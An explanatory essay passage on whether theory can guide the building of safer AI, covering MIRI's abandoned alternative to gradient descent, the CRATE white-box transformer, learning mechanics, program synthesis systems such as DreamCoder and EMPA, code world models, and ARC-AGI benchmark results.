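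His main reason was competitiveness. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI field, so they are unlikely to invent a better way of building AI than everyone else. He therefore wanted to find a way to direct whichever technique was most capable. If a system works because gradient descent improves some measure of competence, this meant looking for a version in which gradient descent improves a combined measure of competence and alignment.

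Christiano also thought that most technical problems either have a solution or are impossible for a clear reason. For example, a learner can't tell from its data which rules will carry over to cases that differ recognisably from its training examples. Nobody had found a comparable reason why capable techniques could not be made safe. Finding one would also be useful, since it would show developers that they had to coordinate instead of relying on a safe system to keep up with unsafe ones.

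He also suspected that good reasoning is as messy as biology, which has a few grand principles, such as evolution, but mostly resists simple rules. The history behind Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" supports this view. MIRI's researchers replied that a subject sometimes looks messy only because nobody has yet found the simple principles behind it.

The two sides agreed most about problems where feedback is hard to get. People can make justified claims about distant galaxies that nobody will visit, so some rules of reasoning must work far beyond the cases anyone can check. A brute-force search might find systems with such rules by testing them on small tasks, but those systems might have goals of their own (inner misalignment). A safe competitor would need another way to acquire equally good rules. Christiano largely agreed and favoured theoretical work on this problem, though not MIRI's existing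 agenda.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, was more pessimistic than either side. He expected aligned systems to cost more to design, maintain and secure for many small reasons that no single impossibility theorem would capture. On that view, a theory could achieve its aims and still produce systems too expensive to compete.

Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI. In 2017 he assessed MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design", which aims for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and decide. Its topics include how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has no time to prove, and how a system could trust a more powerful successor that it can't simulate. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he knew of no case where a complete set of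 axioms had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, and two accomplished researchers had told Dewey only that it inspired them.

Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment work was done, and about a 10 percent chance given the other work he expected. He thought training systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising. He still wanted MIRI's research to continue at roughly its existing size, because hardly anyone else was doing it and he respected the people who were. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, answered that basic theory usually helps indirectly, as probability theory helps designers of learning systems who never build a perfect probabilistic reasoner.

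### MIRI's attempt to replace gradient descent

By then MIRI had begun a programme that, if it worked, would answer some of Dewey's doubts, because it involved building software. One aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start, as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to align (MIRI, 2018). Another was to identify parts of thinking that could be made transparent without going back to purely hand-written symbolic AI. The ideas came from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and drew on type theory, which classifies the expressions in a program and rules out combinations that make no sense.

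MIRI's immediate goal was what it calls deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. It did not try to match machine learning on speed, efficiency or ease of use, and Soares warned that the new algorithms would not sort pictures of cats any time soon. Mathematicians achieved deconfusion about infinity, which misled even the best of them around 1700 but is now routine for students. MIRI hoped to do the same for words like "optimization" and pass the understanding on before anyone built a dangerous system.

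MIRI kept the results private by default and published no technical account of the work. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge it mainly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations. He was still optimistic, and wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to fail soon.

Two years later, MIRI (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the team had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly for a field that expected powerful AI before long. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the research. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

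MIRI published other theoretical work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns reasoners whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. But MIRI described its public research as unrepresentative of the whole, so nobody can judge the private programme by these papers.

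The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether an alternative to gradient descent is possible. If someone thought the odds were even, and that a team like this would have a one in ten chance of succeeding within three years if an alternative existed, the failure should lower their estimate only from 50 percent to about 47. It is stronger evidence that such an alternative would be hard to find. This was the largest research effort at an organisation that spent over $7 million in 2020, and its staff gave up even though they believed in it and didn't require their approach to compete on efficiency. Because they published no code, theorems or failed designs, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and a new team could unknowingly repeat the same mistakes.

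In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that AI researchers used to seek a theory of minds and now mostly train enormous networks. He still thinks alignment needs such a theory, but expects it to make AI more capable before it makes AI safe, because anyone who understands how a system works will also see how to improve it. The theory would then have to be right the first time a system could really take power, a situation no laboratory test fully reproduces. A theory can pass a vast number of tests and still fail under new conditions, as Newtonian mechanics does at speeds near that of light.

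One reader found it odd to say that AI became less scientific just when researchers had working systems to study. That is a fair complaint about the history, but it doesn't address the point about the first real trial.

The essay also proposes a practical test of understanding. Researchers who understood trained networks could hand-write small programs that do some of what now requires training, and could predict strange failures before anyone observed them. This test is useful for judging the white-box transformer, which its designers call fully mathematically interpretable.

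### An objective for a transformer

The transformer is the standard design behind language models and many image models. It splits its input into tokens, such as words or small square patches of a picture, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step passes information between tokens, and a second step, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, then transforms each token separately. Engineers arrived at this design largely by experiment.

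Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, started with a claim about what the layers should achieve and worked out layers to achieve it. They called the result CRATE. In their view, a good representation places tokens in a few separate groups, each of which varies in only a few directions, and describes each token with as few non-zero numbers as possible. CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, turns this into a quantity to maximize:

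E[ R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀ ], where Z = f(X)

X is the input, a table with one column for each of N tokens. The network f turns it into Z, a table with d numbers for each token. E means the average over inputs. U stands for K tables, U₁ to U_K. Each lists p perpendicular directions that span a subspace, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line or plane through the origin. ‖Z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in Z, and λ sets how heavily they count against the representation.

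R and Rᶜ estimate how much information it takes to store the tokens to within a chosen precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det( I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ )

Rᶜ(Z; U) = Σₖ ½ log det( I + (p/Nε²) (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ) )

The superscript T means rows and columns swap places, I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and det is the determinant, which measures volume. R is large when the tokens spread out in many directions. UₖᵀZ is the part of the tokens that lies in subspace k, so Rᶜ is how much data it takes to store the tokens one subspace at a time. The objective rewards tokens that are varied overall but take little data to store within the subspaces.

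A small example shows why all three terms are there. It has two tokens of two numbers each, the subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes, and ε is 1.

| The two tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 4 |

Minimizing Rᶜ alone would favour the first row, in which the two tokens have collapsed into one. Subtracting Rᶜ from R corrects this, but doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, which is the same arrangement turned by 45 degrees. Counting non-zero entries favours the second row, which has fewer of them.

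### From the objective to the layers

Yu and colleagues turned the objective into a network using a technique called unrolling. *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) explains that the designer picks an algorithm that improves some quantity step by step and makes each layer carry out one step. These steps change the representation Z as an image passes through the network, while training separately changes the weights.

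CRATE's attention step tries to reduce Rᶜ. Write c for p/Nε² and Gₖ for (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ), a table that records how similar each pair of tokens looks within subspace k. The gradient of Rᶜ with respect to Z is

c Σₖ Uₖ UₖᵀZ (I + cGₖ)⁻¹

A small step against this gradient lowers Rᶜ, but the inverse at the end is expensive to compute. When cGₖ is small, the inverse is close to I − cGₖ. Yu and colleagues also want each token to draw only on others from its own group, so they replace Gₖ with softmax(Gₖ), which turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to one. The step then becomes, for a step size κ,

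Z′ ≈ (1 − κc) Z + κc · MSSA(Z), where MSSA(Z) = c Σₖ Uₖ (UₖᵀZ) softmax(Gₖ)

Within each subspace, MSSA replaces each token with a weighted average of the tokens it resembles, then adds up the results over all the subspaces. This is almost exactly what attention does. An ordinary transformer learns three separate matrices for each attention head, one for queries, one for the keys they are matched against, and one for the values that are averaged. CRATE uses Uₖ for all three.

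The second step handles the other two terms, which should keep the tokens varied and make them sparse. Improving R directly would also require an expensive inverse. The designers instead introduced a table D, called a dictionary, whose columns are nearly perpendicular, and looked for sparse tokens Z″ such that DZ″ is close to Z′. Because D is nearly a rotation, R stays about the same. They also replaced the count of non-zero entries with the sum of the entries' sizes, which is easier to minimize, and required every entry to be zero or more. One step of a standard algorithm for this problem, called ISTA, is

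Z″ = ReLU( Z′ + ηDᵀ(Z′ − DZ′) − ηλ )

The middle term moves the tokens towards a better match, the last term subtracts a small amount from every entry, and ReLU sets anything negative to zero. The step size is η. This step replaces the multilayer perceptron.

The derivation is elegant and gives every table of weights a stated purpose. But it relies on several approximations, and the network that Yu and colleagues built simplifies the first step further, to Z′ = Z + MSSA(Z). The derivation doesn't guarantee that a layer will improve the objective.

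It also doesn't specify the values in U and D. Gradient descent finds separate values for each layer during training. In the main experiments, the training objective rewards correct image labels and doesn't include sparse rate reduction. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook that presents CRATE, also separates the steps that improve the representation from the training that learns the subspaces and dictionaries.

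The designers therefore measured Rᶜ and sparsity at each layer for 1,000 images to check whether the layers worked as intended. Both usually improved from layer to layer, but sparsity got worse at the last layer. In an untrained network, the layers did not improve the objective effectively.

That result is encouraging because an engineer can measure whether a layer of CRATE is serving its purpose, whereas an ordinary transformer's layers have no stated purpose to check. But the result was measured on a sample of images, while insertion sort can be shown to work without testing it on samples. CRATE also fails Soares's proposed test of understanding, since nobody could write its subspaces by hand. According to the theory, each subspace holds tokens of a similar kind, but which kind is learned in training.

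### How well the white-box transformer works

The first CRATE models performed respectably on ImageNet, a standard test in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Yu and colleagues compared them with ViT, the usual transformer for images.

| Model | Weights (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1 | 69.2 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8 | 70.8 |
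| CRATE-Large | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 71.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 72.4 |

CRATE's developers describe its performance as very close to ViT's. At around 22 million weights, CRATE trailed by only 1.6 percentage points. But the smallest ViT slightly outperformed the largest CRATE, even though it had less than a thirteenth as many weights. More than tripling CRATE's size, from Base to Large, improved its score by only half a percentage point.

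Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, blamed the sparsity step, which has an eighth as many weights as the multilayer perceptron it replaces. Their new version, CRATE-α, made three changes that together raised a Base-sized model's accuracy from 68.5 to 76.5 percent. A dictionary four times as wide, applied over two steps, contributed 5.3 points. A second, separate dictionary for turning the sparse code back into tokens contributed 2.0. Adding the step's output to its input, instead of replacing the input, contributed 0.7.

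Each change also made the step more like an ordinary multilayer perceptron, which has two separate tables of that width and adds its result to its input. The second dictionary is the hardest change to reconcile with the theory, because the original derivation uses a single dictionary both to define the sparse code and to reconstruct the tokens from it, and gives no reason to use two. Yang and colleagues maintain that the mathematical interpretation still holds, but CRATE became more accurate partly by giving up some of the structure that distinguished it from a standard transformer.

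After training on a bigger collection of images, the larger CRATE-α models reached 83.2 percent at Base size and 85.1 percent at Large. Both divided images into patches 8 pixels wide, which gives four times as many tokens as 16-pixel patches and needs far more computation. With 16-pixel patches, the Base model reached 81.2 percent, compared with the 84.0 percent that Yang and colleagues quote for the corresponding ViT. A still larger version learned from images paired with text and reached 72.3 percent on ImageNet without training on its labels, but an ordinary transformer that the researchers trained for comparison did better.

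The gap was wider for language. A CRATE-α model with 120 million weights had a prediction loss of 3.14 on web text, while GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had a loss of 2.85 at a similar size. A loss of 3.14 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 23 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 2.85 to a choice among about 17. The comparison is a little unfair to CRATE-α, which had completed only 55 percent of its planned training.

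CRATE's internal features seem easier to relate to things in the picture. Yang and colleagues used them to outline objects in photographs, although the networks had learned only to label whole images. The Large CRATE-α scored 1.4 out of 100 on a standard measure, compared with 0.4 for a Base-sized ViT. CRATE clearly did better, but its score is still very poor for anyone who needs to know what the network has seen.

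Researchers have kept developing the approach. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes a version whose attention needs less computation and others that learn without labels. It also derives its own network, made only of attention steps. CRATE shows that theory can produce a working architecture with a moderate loss of accuracy. The structure narrows the model class, but gradient descent still searches within it, and that search determines what matters most for safety.

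### Theory as a guide to training

Other theorists take trained networks as they are and look for laws that govern training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a science is emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. Like physicists who study gases, they want to predict overall quantities without tracking every weight.

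Their most familiar example is the scaling law. Within one family of networks, the loss (the error on new data) is roughly aC⁻ᵇ, where C is the computing power used in training and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11 percent. Similar laws hold for the number of weights and the amount of data. Developers can measure the trend on small networks and use it to decide how to spend a large budget. No theory can yet reliably predict b in realistic cases.

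Theory has been more directly useful for choosing hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts. One of the most important is the learning rate, which determines how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers can't copy the value that worked on a small one. Theorists studied what happens as the width grows without limit, and found that every sensible way of adjusting the settings either leaves the network's internal features at their random starting values or lets them change as the network learns.

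Useful networks need the second outcome, and the theory gives the settings that produce it, known as the maximal update parameterization. With these settings, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as width increases, so engineers can tune a small network and reuse that learning rate on a large one. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes.

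Theorists can also explain some of what happens during training. Suppose the loss is a simple valley, ½sw², where w is a weight and s is how sharply the valley curves. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηs)w, so if s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that used all the data at every step, the sharpest curvature around real networks rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Later work explained that training doesn't diverge at that point because the overshooting itself pushes the network towards places where the loss curves less.

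All of this makes the search more efficient and predictable, but it is still a search by gradient descent. Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice and that a full account of large language models will take considerable time.

Their claims for safety are mostly about what a mature theory could do. They hope it would identify the quantities that matter in large models, which would help regulators describe what they are regulating and help developers oversee it. They also want it to support mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal numbers, or that only a few concepts are active at a time. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how such structures form.

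Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own field furthest from psychology. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves a large gap. Two networks with the same loss can still behave differently in situations absent from their training, so even a perfect scaling law would not show which one was safe. Nobody can write down a formula for telling cats from dogs, and a formula for what a network is trying to do would probably be harder still.

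The practical successes so far, scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer, mainly help developers train larger networks with less waste. This fits Soares's prediction that better understanding of AI would make AI more capable before making it safe.

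## Learning programs instead of network weights

Every table of weights in the white-box transformer has a known purpose, but gradient descent still chose the numbers in it. In program synthesis, the computer instead searches for a short program in a language people can read, so they can follow the result line by line even if the search was automatic.

### The cost of finding a program

A synthesizer starts from primitives, the basic operations of its language, such as taking the first item of a list or adding one. Rules determine which operations can use the output of which others. Many programs can fit a few examples, and the synthesizer usually picks the shortest. Suppose the only example turns "Alan Turing" into "A.T." The shortest program that fits might print "A.T." whatever the input. A second example, turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", rules that program out. A program could still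 list both names with their initials, but it would get longer with every new name, while a program that takes the first letter of each word would stay the same length.

Blind search quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer. With 30 primitives, there are 30^10 sequences of ten, or about 6 × 10^14, and a computer testing a million a second would need almost 19 years to try them all. If a guide ranks the primitives at each step and the right one is always in its top three, the search only has to cover 3^10 = 59,049 programs, which the same computer can test in under a tenth of a second. The guide has to be very reliable, though. If the right primitive is in the top three 95 percent of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the search includes the right program only about 60 percent of the time.

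A better language also makes the search easier. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) estimate the difficulty of the search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. If five new functions each combine several primitives, and the program then needs only four steps with 35 choices at each, there are 35^4, or about 1.5 million, candidates to search, even without a guide.

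A learner choosing among all 30^10 programs needs about 3,900 examples to be 99 percent sure of 99 percent accuracy, according to the sample bound for finite classes. Synthesizers often get 5 to 15. They can succeed with so few only if the right program is short in the synthesizer's language, so their success depends heavily on who chooses that language.

### From pen strokes to a growing library

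In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum presented Bayesian Program Learning, a system that used a language designed for handwriting. It represented each character as a small program for drawing it, made of pen strokes, the simpler movements within each stroke, and the places where strokes meet. It learned from known alphabets which movements and arrangements were common. When it saw one character from a new alphabet, it looked for the drawing program most likely to have produced it. It could then recognise other people's versions of the character about as well as human volunteers could. One example was enough because the designers had built in so much knowledge of how people write, but this also limited the system to things drawn with a pen.

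Ellis and colleagues designed DreamCoder to develop its own programming language. It works in cycles of three phases. In the wake phase, a neural network estimates which programs are likely to solve each task, and DreamCoder tries them, starting with the most likely, and checks each one against the task's examples. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites its solutions in many equivalent ways and looks for fragments that recur. It adds a fragment to its library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the dreaming phase, it builds random programs from the library, turns them into practice tasks, and trains the network to predict the solutions to both the practice tasks and the real ones.

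DreamCoder learned to sort lists this way. It first invented a function that filters a list, then used it to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and then sorted a list by taking the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The finished program makes five calls to the library, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written in the original primitives, the same program needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. Whether a program is short therefore depends heavily on the language, as Sterkenburg and colleagues objected about simplicity in general.

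DreamCoder found its sorting program from examples, much as the programmer in Flint's story might have trained a sorting network. But anyone who doubts the program can work out from its code what it does with repeated numbers or an empty list. The neural network that guides the search is opaque, but it can do less harm than a network that gives the answers itself. Bad guidance may slow DreamCoder down or make it miss a solution, but any program it accepts must still reproduce the examples.

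The library also made DreamCoder much more capable. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards, with ten minutes for each problem. The competition's best entry had solved 82.4 percent with an hour and eight processors per problem, and DreamCoder solved 84.3 percent under those conditions. Ellis and colleagues also gave it numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Starting with only arithmetic and basic list operations, it built the main operations of vector algebra and learned 93 percent of the laws and identities.

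Starting with less knowledge took a lot of computation. When Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a few operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, it needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 exercises typical of introductory programming courses. All of these tasks were also small and had answers that a computer could check.

### Learning the rules of a game

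DreamCoder learned from examples that people had prepared, but an agent in an unfamiliar game has to collect its own. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that learns a game's rules while playing. Its model class consists of descriptions in a small language for Atari-like games. Each description specifies how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. Even with ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10^37 descriptions are possible.

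EMPA scores each description θ by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

A description scores well if it was plausible beforehand and makes the states EMPA has seen, s, likely given the actions it took, a. EMPA uses the best description as a simulator and searches through imagined futures for a plan. It also plans experiments, such as finding a route to a kind of object it has never touched to see what happens when it touches one.

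Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games and compared it with 300 human players and with DDQN, which trains a neural network by trial and error. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had won no others after a million steps.

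Much of the gap comes from what the designers gave EMPA. It receives a list of objects and their positions, while DDQN has to learn what matters in each game from scratch. EMPA also describes the games in a subset of the language used to write them, so an accurate description is usually available. Tsividis and colleagues do not treat DDQN as a serious rival, since people finish most of these games while DDQN is still moving at random. They wanted to measure how much built-in knowledge helps, and in these games it helps a lot. Planning also mattered, because EMPA failed badly in many games when they made it explore at random.

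EMPA is one of the clearest examples of a capable agent built without unstructured search, since it needs no trained network. It can still infer the wrong winning condition and pursue it efficiently, though a person could read the mistaken rule. EMPA's language is also too small to describe most of the world outside these games.

### World models written as code

Large language models are trained on a lot of code, so they can propose programs in an ordinary language such as Python instead of a small language whose primitives a designer must first choose. A world model written this way is a program that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state.

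WorldCoder (2024) uses a language model to write a Python world model as the agent interacts with an environment, then adapts the code to new environments instead of starting again (*Agentic World Modeling*, 2026). It revises the program when its predictions don't match what happened, and uses it for planning. PoE-World (2025) splits the model into many small programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as how a ball bounces. It multiplies their predictions together, giving more weight to programs that fit the data better. A new rule can be added as another small program without rewriting the rest.

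According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Google DeepMind's code world model system (Lehrach et al., 2025) uses a language model to translate a game's rules from English into Python, then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. A person can check the program against the rulebook, which nobody could do with MuZero's hidden states.

Planning through code can also work much better than planning through a language model's own predictions. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a test in which a planner tried every sequence of three actions inside a verified program. It planned a whole episode in 0.03 seconds and scored 7.5, the same as when it planned with the real environment. When a language model predicted the next states instead, planning took 86 seconds and the score was 0.0, worse than the 3.8 for random actions. The comparison is not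 quite fair, because cost limited the language model to two actions ahead and the planner treated any reply it couldn't parse as a state in which nothing had changed.

The verified program could be perfect because the environment was a small program, but physical environments are harder to capture in code. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) reports 69.0 percent mean planning success for a system that writes the dynamics of its environment as code, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier code-based method. In navigation and grasping, the system did almost as well as planning with the true simulator, but it did worse at pushing objects. Checking a few promising plans in the true simulator closed most of that gap, but a robot in the physical world has no such simulator. Other systems write only part of the world as code. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state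 of a visual world in a program, and a trained video model draws that world.

Readable code is also not always understandable. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a program that multiplies numbers by looking up each answer in an enormous table of unknown origin. Each entry is easy to read, but finding 120 of them correct gives no reason to trust the unchecked ones. A world model can have the same fault. A language model asked to write a program that reproduces a record of 500 moves could add a special case for every surprise, and the program would match the record perfectly but fail in the next room. Worden wants a theory simple enough to predict untested cases, and he argues that a world model used to control AI must also cover people and society, which is far beyond the scope of any code world model described here.

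The language model that writes the code came from unstructured search, and nobody can read its reasons for choosing one rule over another. This matters much more if the language model also chooses the actions. If a separate planner chooses every action by running the program, the language model can affect the actions only through code that people can inspect.

### Puzzles with a new rule every time

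In 2019, François Chollet published a collection of puzzles called ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, since a system can do well on familiar tasks because it has practised them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule. The test taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid, with two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules only require ideas that children learn by about the age of four, such as objects and simple counting. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97 and 98 percent.

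The puzzles seem ideal for program synthesis, because each puzzle's rule is a program and its pairs are examples of what the program should do. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, used brute-force search over hand-written primitives and solved about 20 percent. This approach dominated for the next three years, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

Then trained networks overtook it. In 2024, competitors had success with test-time training, which continues a trained network's gradient descent on each new puzzle's examples before it answers. The foundation puts the top score at 53.5 percent, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits a team called MindsAI with 55.5 percent. Test-time training also produces a new solver for every puzzle, but the solver is a set of adjusted weights that nobody can read.

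Some very small networks did well too. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, stores a draft answer and a set of numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, which start at random for every puzzle. Gradient descent then adjusts them to find a compact description of that puzzle, using only that puzzle as training data. Like program synthesis, CompressARC favors short descriptions, but it doesn't build them from readable primitives.

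| System | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program search, 2020 winner | about 20 | – |
| CompressARC, 76,000 weights | 20 | 4 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million weights | 45 | 8 |
| Test-time training, 2024 | 53.5 | – |
| NVARC, 4 billion weights, 2025 winner | – | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 |

The scores come from several test sets and were achieved with very different budgets, so small differences mean little. The second version, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about ten times as long to solve as those in the first. NVARC, which won that year's competition, combined test-time training with large amounts of synthetic training data and spent about $0.20 per puzzle.

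Program synthesis had also changed by then. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each used language models to propose solutions, test them on the example pairs and improve the best ones. Pang's system wrote Python and built up a library, much like DreamCoder, while Berman's wrote programs in English. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop to improve algorithms. The company Poetiq put a loop of this kind around Google's Gemini 3 Pro and raised its score on the second version from 31 to 54 percent, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

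Claude Opus 5 then reached 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Some of the progress on these two versions may come from practice with the format. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering although nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC. They suspect that models have trained on many similar puzzles but can't say how much this helped.

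### GPT-6 Astra and two harnesses

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, has at most seven kinds of action, and must find out what the actions do and how to win. Every game has at least six levels. If a typical successful human player needs h actions for a level and the system needs s, the system scores (h/s)² for that level, up to a limit of 1.15. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 0.25. Each level is weighted by its number, so winning only the first three of six levels at human speed earns (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29 percent.

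The best AI systems scored below 1 percent when the games came out, and Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model sees and remembers. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets long.

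| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The weights are the same with both harnesses, so the gap comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. TNW also warns against comparing the 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as many reports did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

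OpenAI had reported a similar effect with Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

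The Adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. Chollet considers this difference decisive, and in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. The case for excluding them is strong, because The Decoder reports that one hand-made harness scored 97.1 percent on a game its makers knew and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one.

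The gap between Astra's two scores is therefore evidence for general structure that lets a trained network use what it has already worked out, not for building in solutions. It also means that testing a model on its own can badly underestimate what it will do with a better memory.

The memory that helped so much is reasoning that the Adapter preserves but outsiders can't see. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only its visible notes, and at maximum effort it scores 36 points lower at a higher cost. Some of that loss may come from how the Standard harness handles long histories, rather than from keeping the memory readable. But a developer who wanted Astra's memory to be readable would still lose a lot of performance on this test.

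### Does a capable model need the structure?

Hand-written structure can greatly help a weaker model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes an entry in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, which allows one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. Banwait's first attempt used a borrowed harness and scored at most 0.27. He then wrote ordinary code that finds the objects in each frame, tracks them and works out facts such as which places the player can reach. With this code and other improvements, an open language model scored 16.53 on the hidden games. The winner of the competition's first milestone prize had scored 1.21 with a different language model, so the perception code alone may not explain the difference.

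Banwait's code separates calculations from guesses. On 23 games he had not used in development, its geometric statements were always correct, but its guesses about what the objects were for were right only 6 to 50 percent of the time. He therefore labels each guess as such and pairs it with a short test, usually a single action. This fits the history of chess engines, where exact and general structure such as alpha-beta pruning lasted longer than human judgements about particular positions.

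In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tested more directly whether an agent benefits from writing its world model as code. He compared four versions of an agent built on OpenAI's models. The first kept its theory of the game in ordinary text. The second had to write it as a program, and the third also received regular prompts to simplify the program. The fourth had to simplify its program and check that it reproduced every recorded frame exactly. All four could run code at any time. Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

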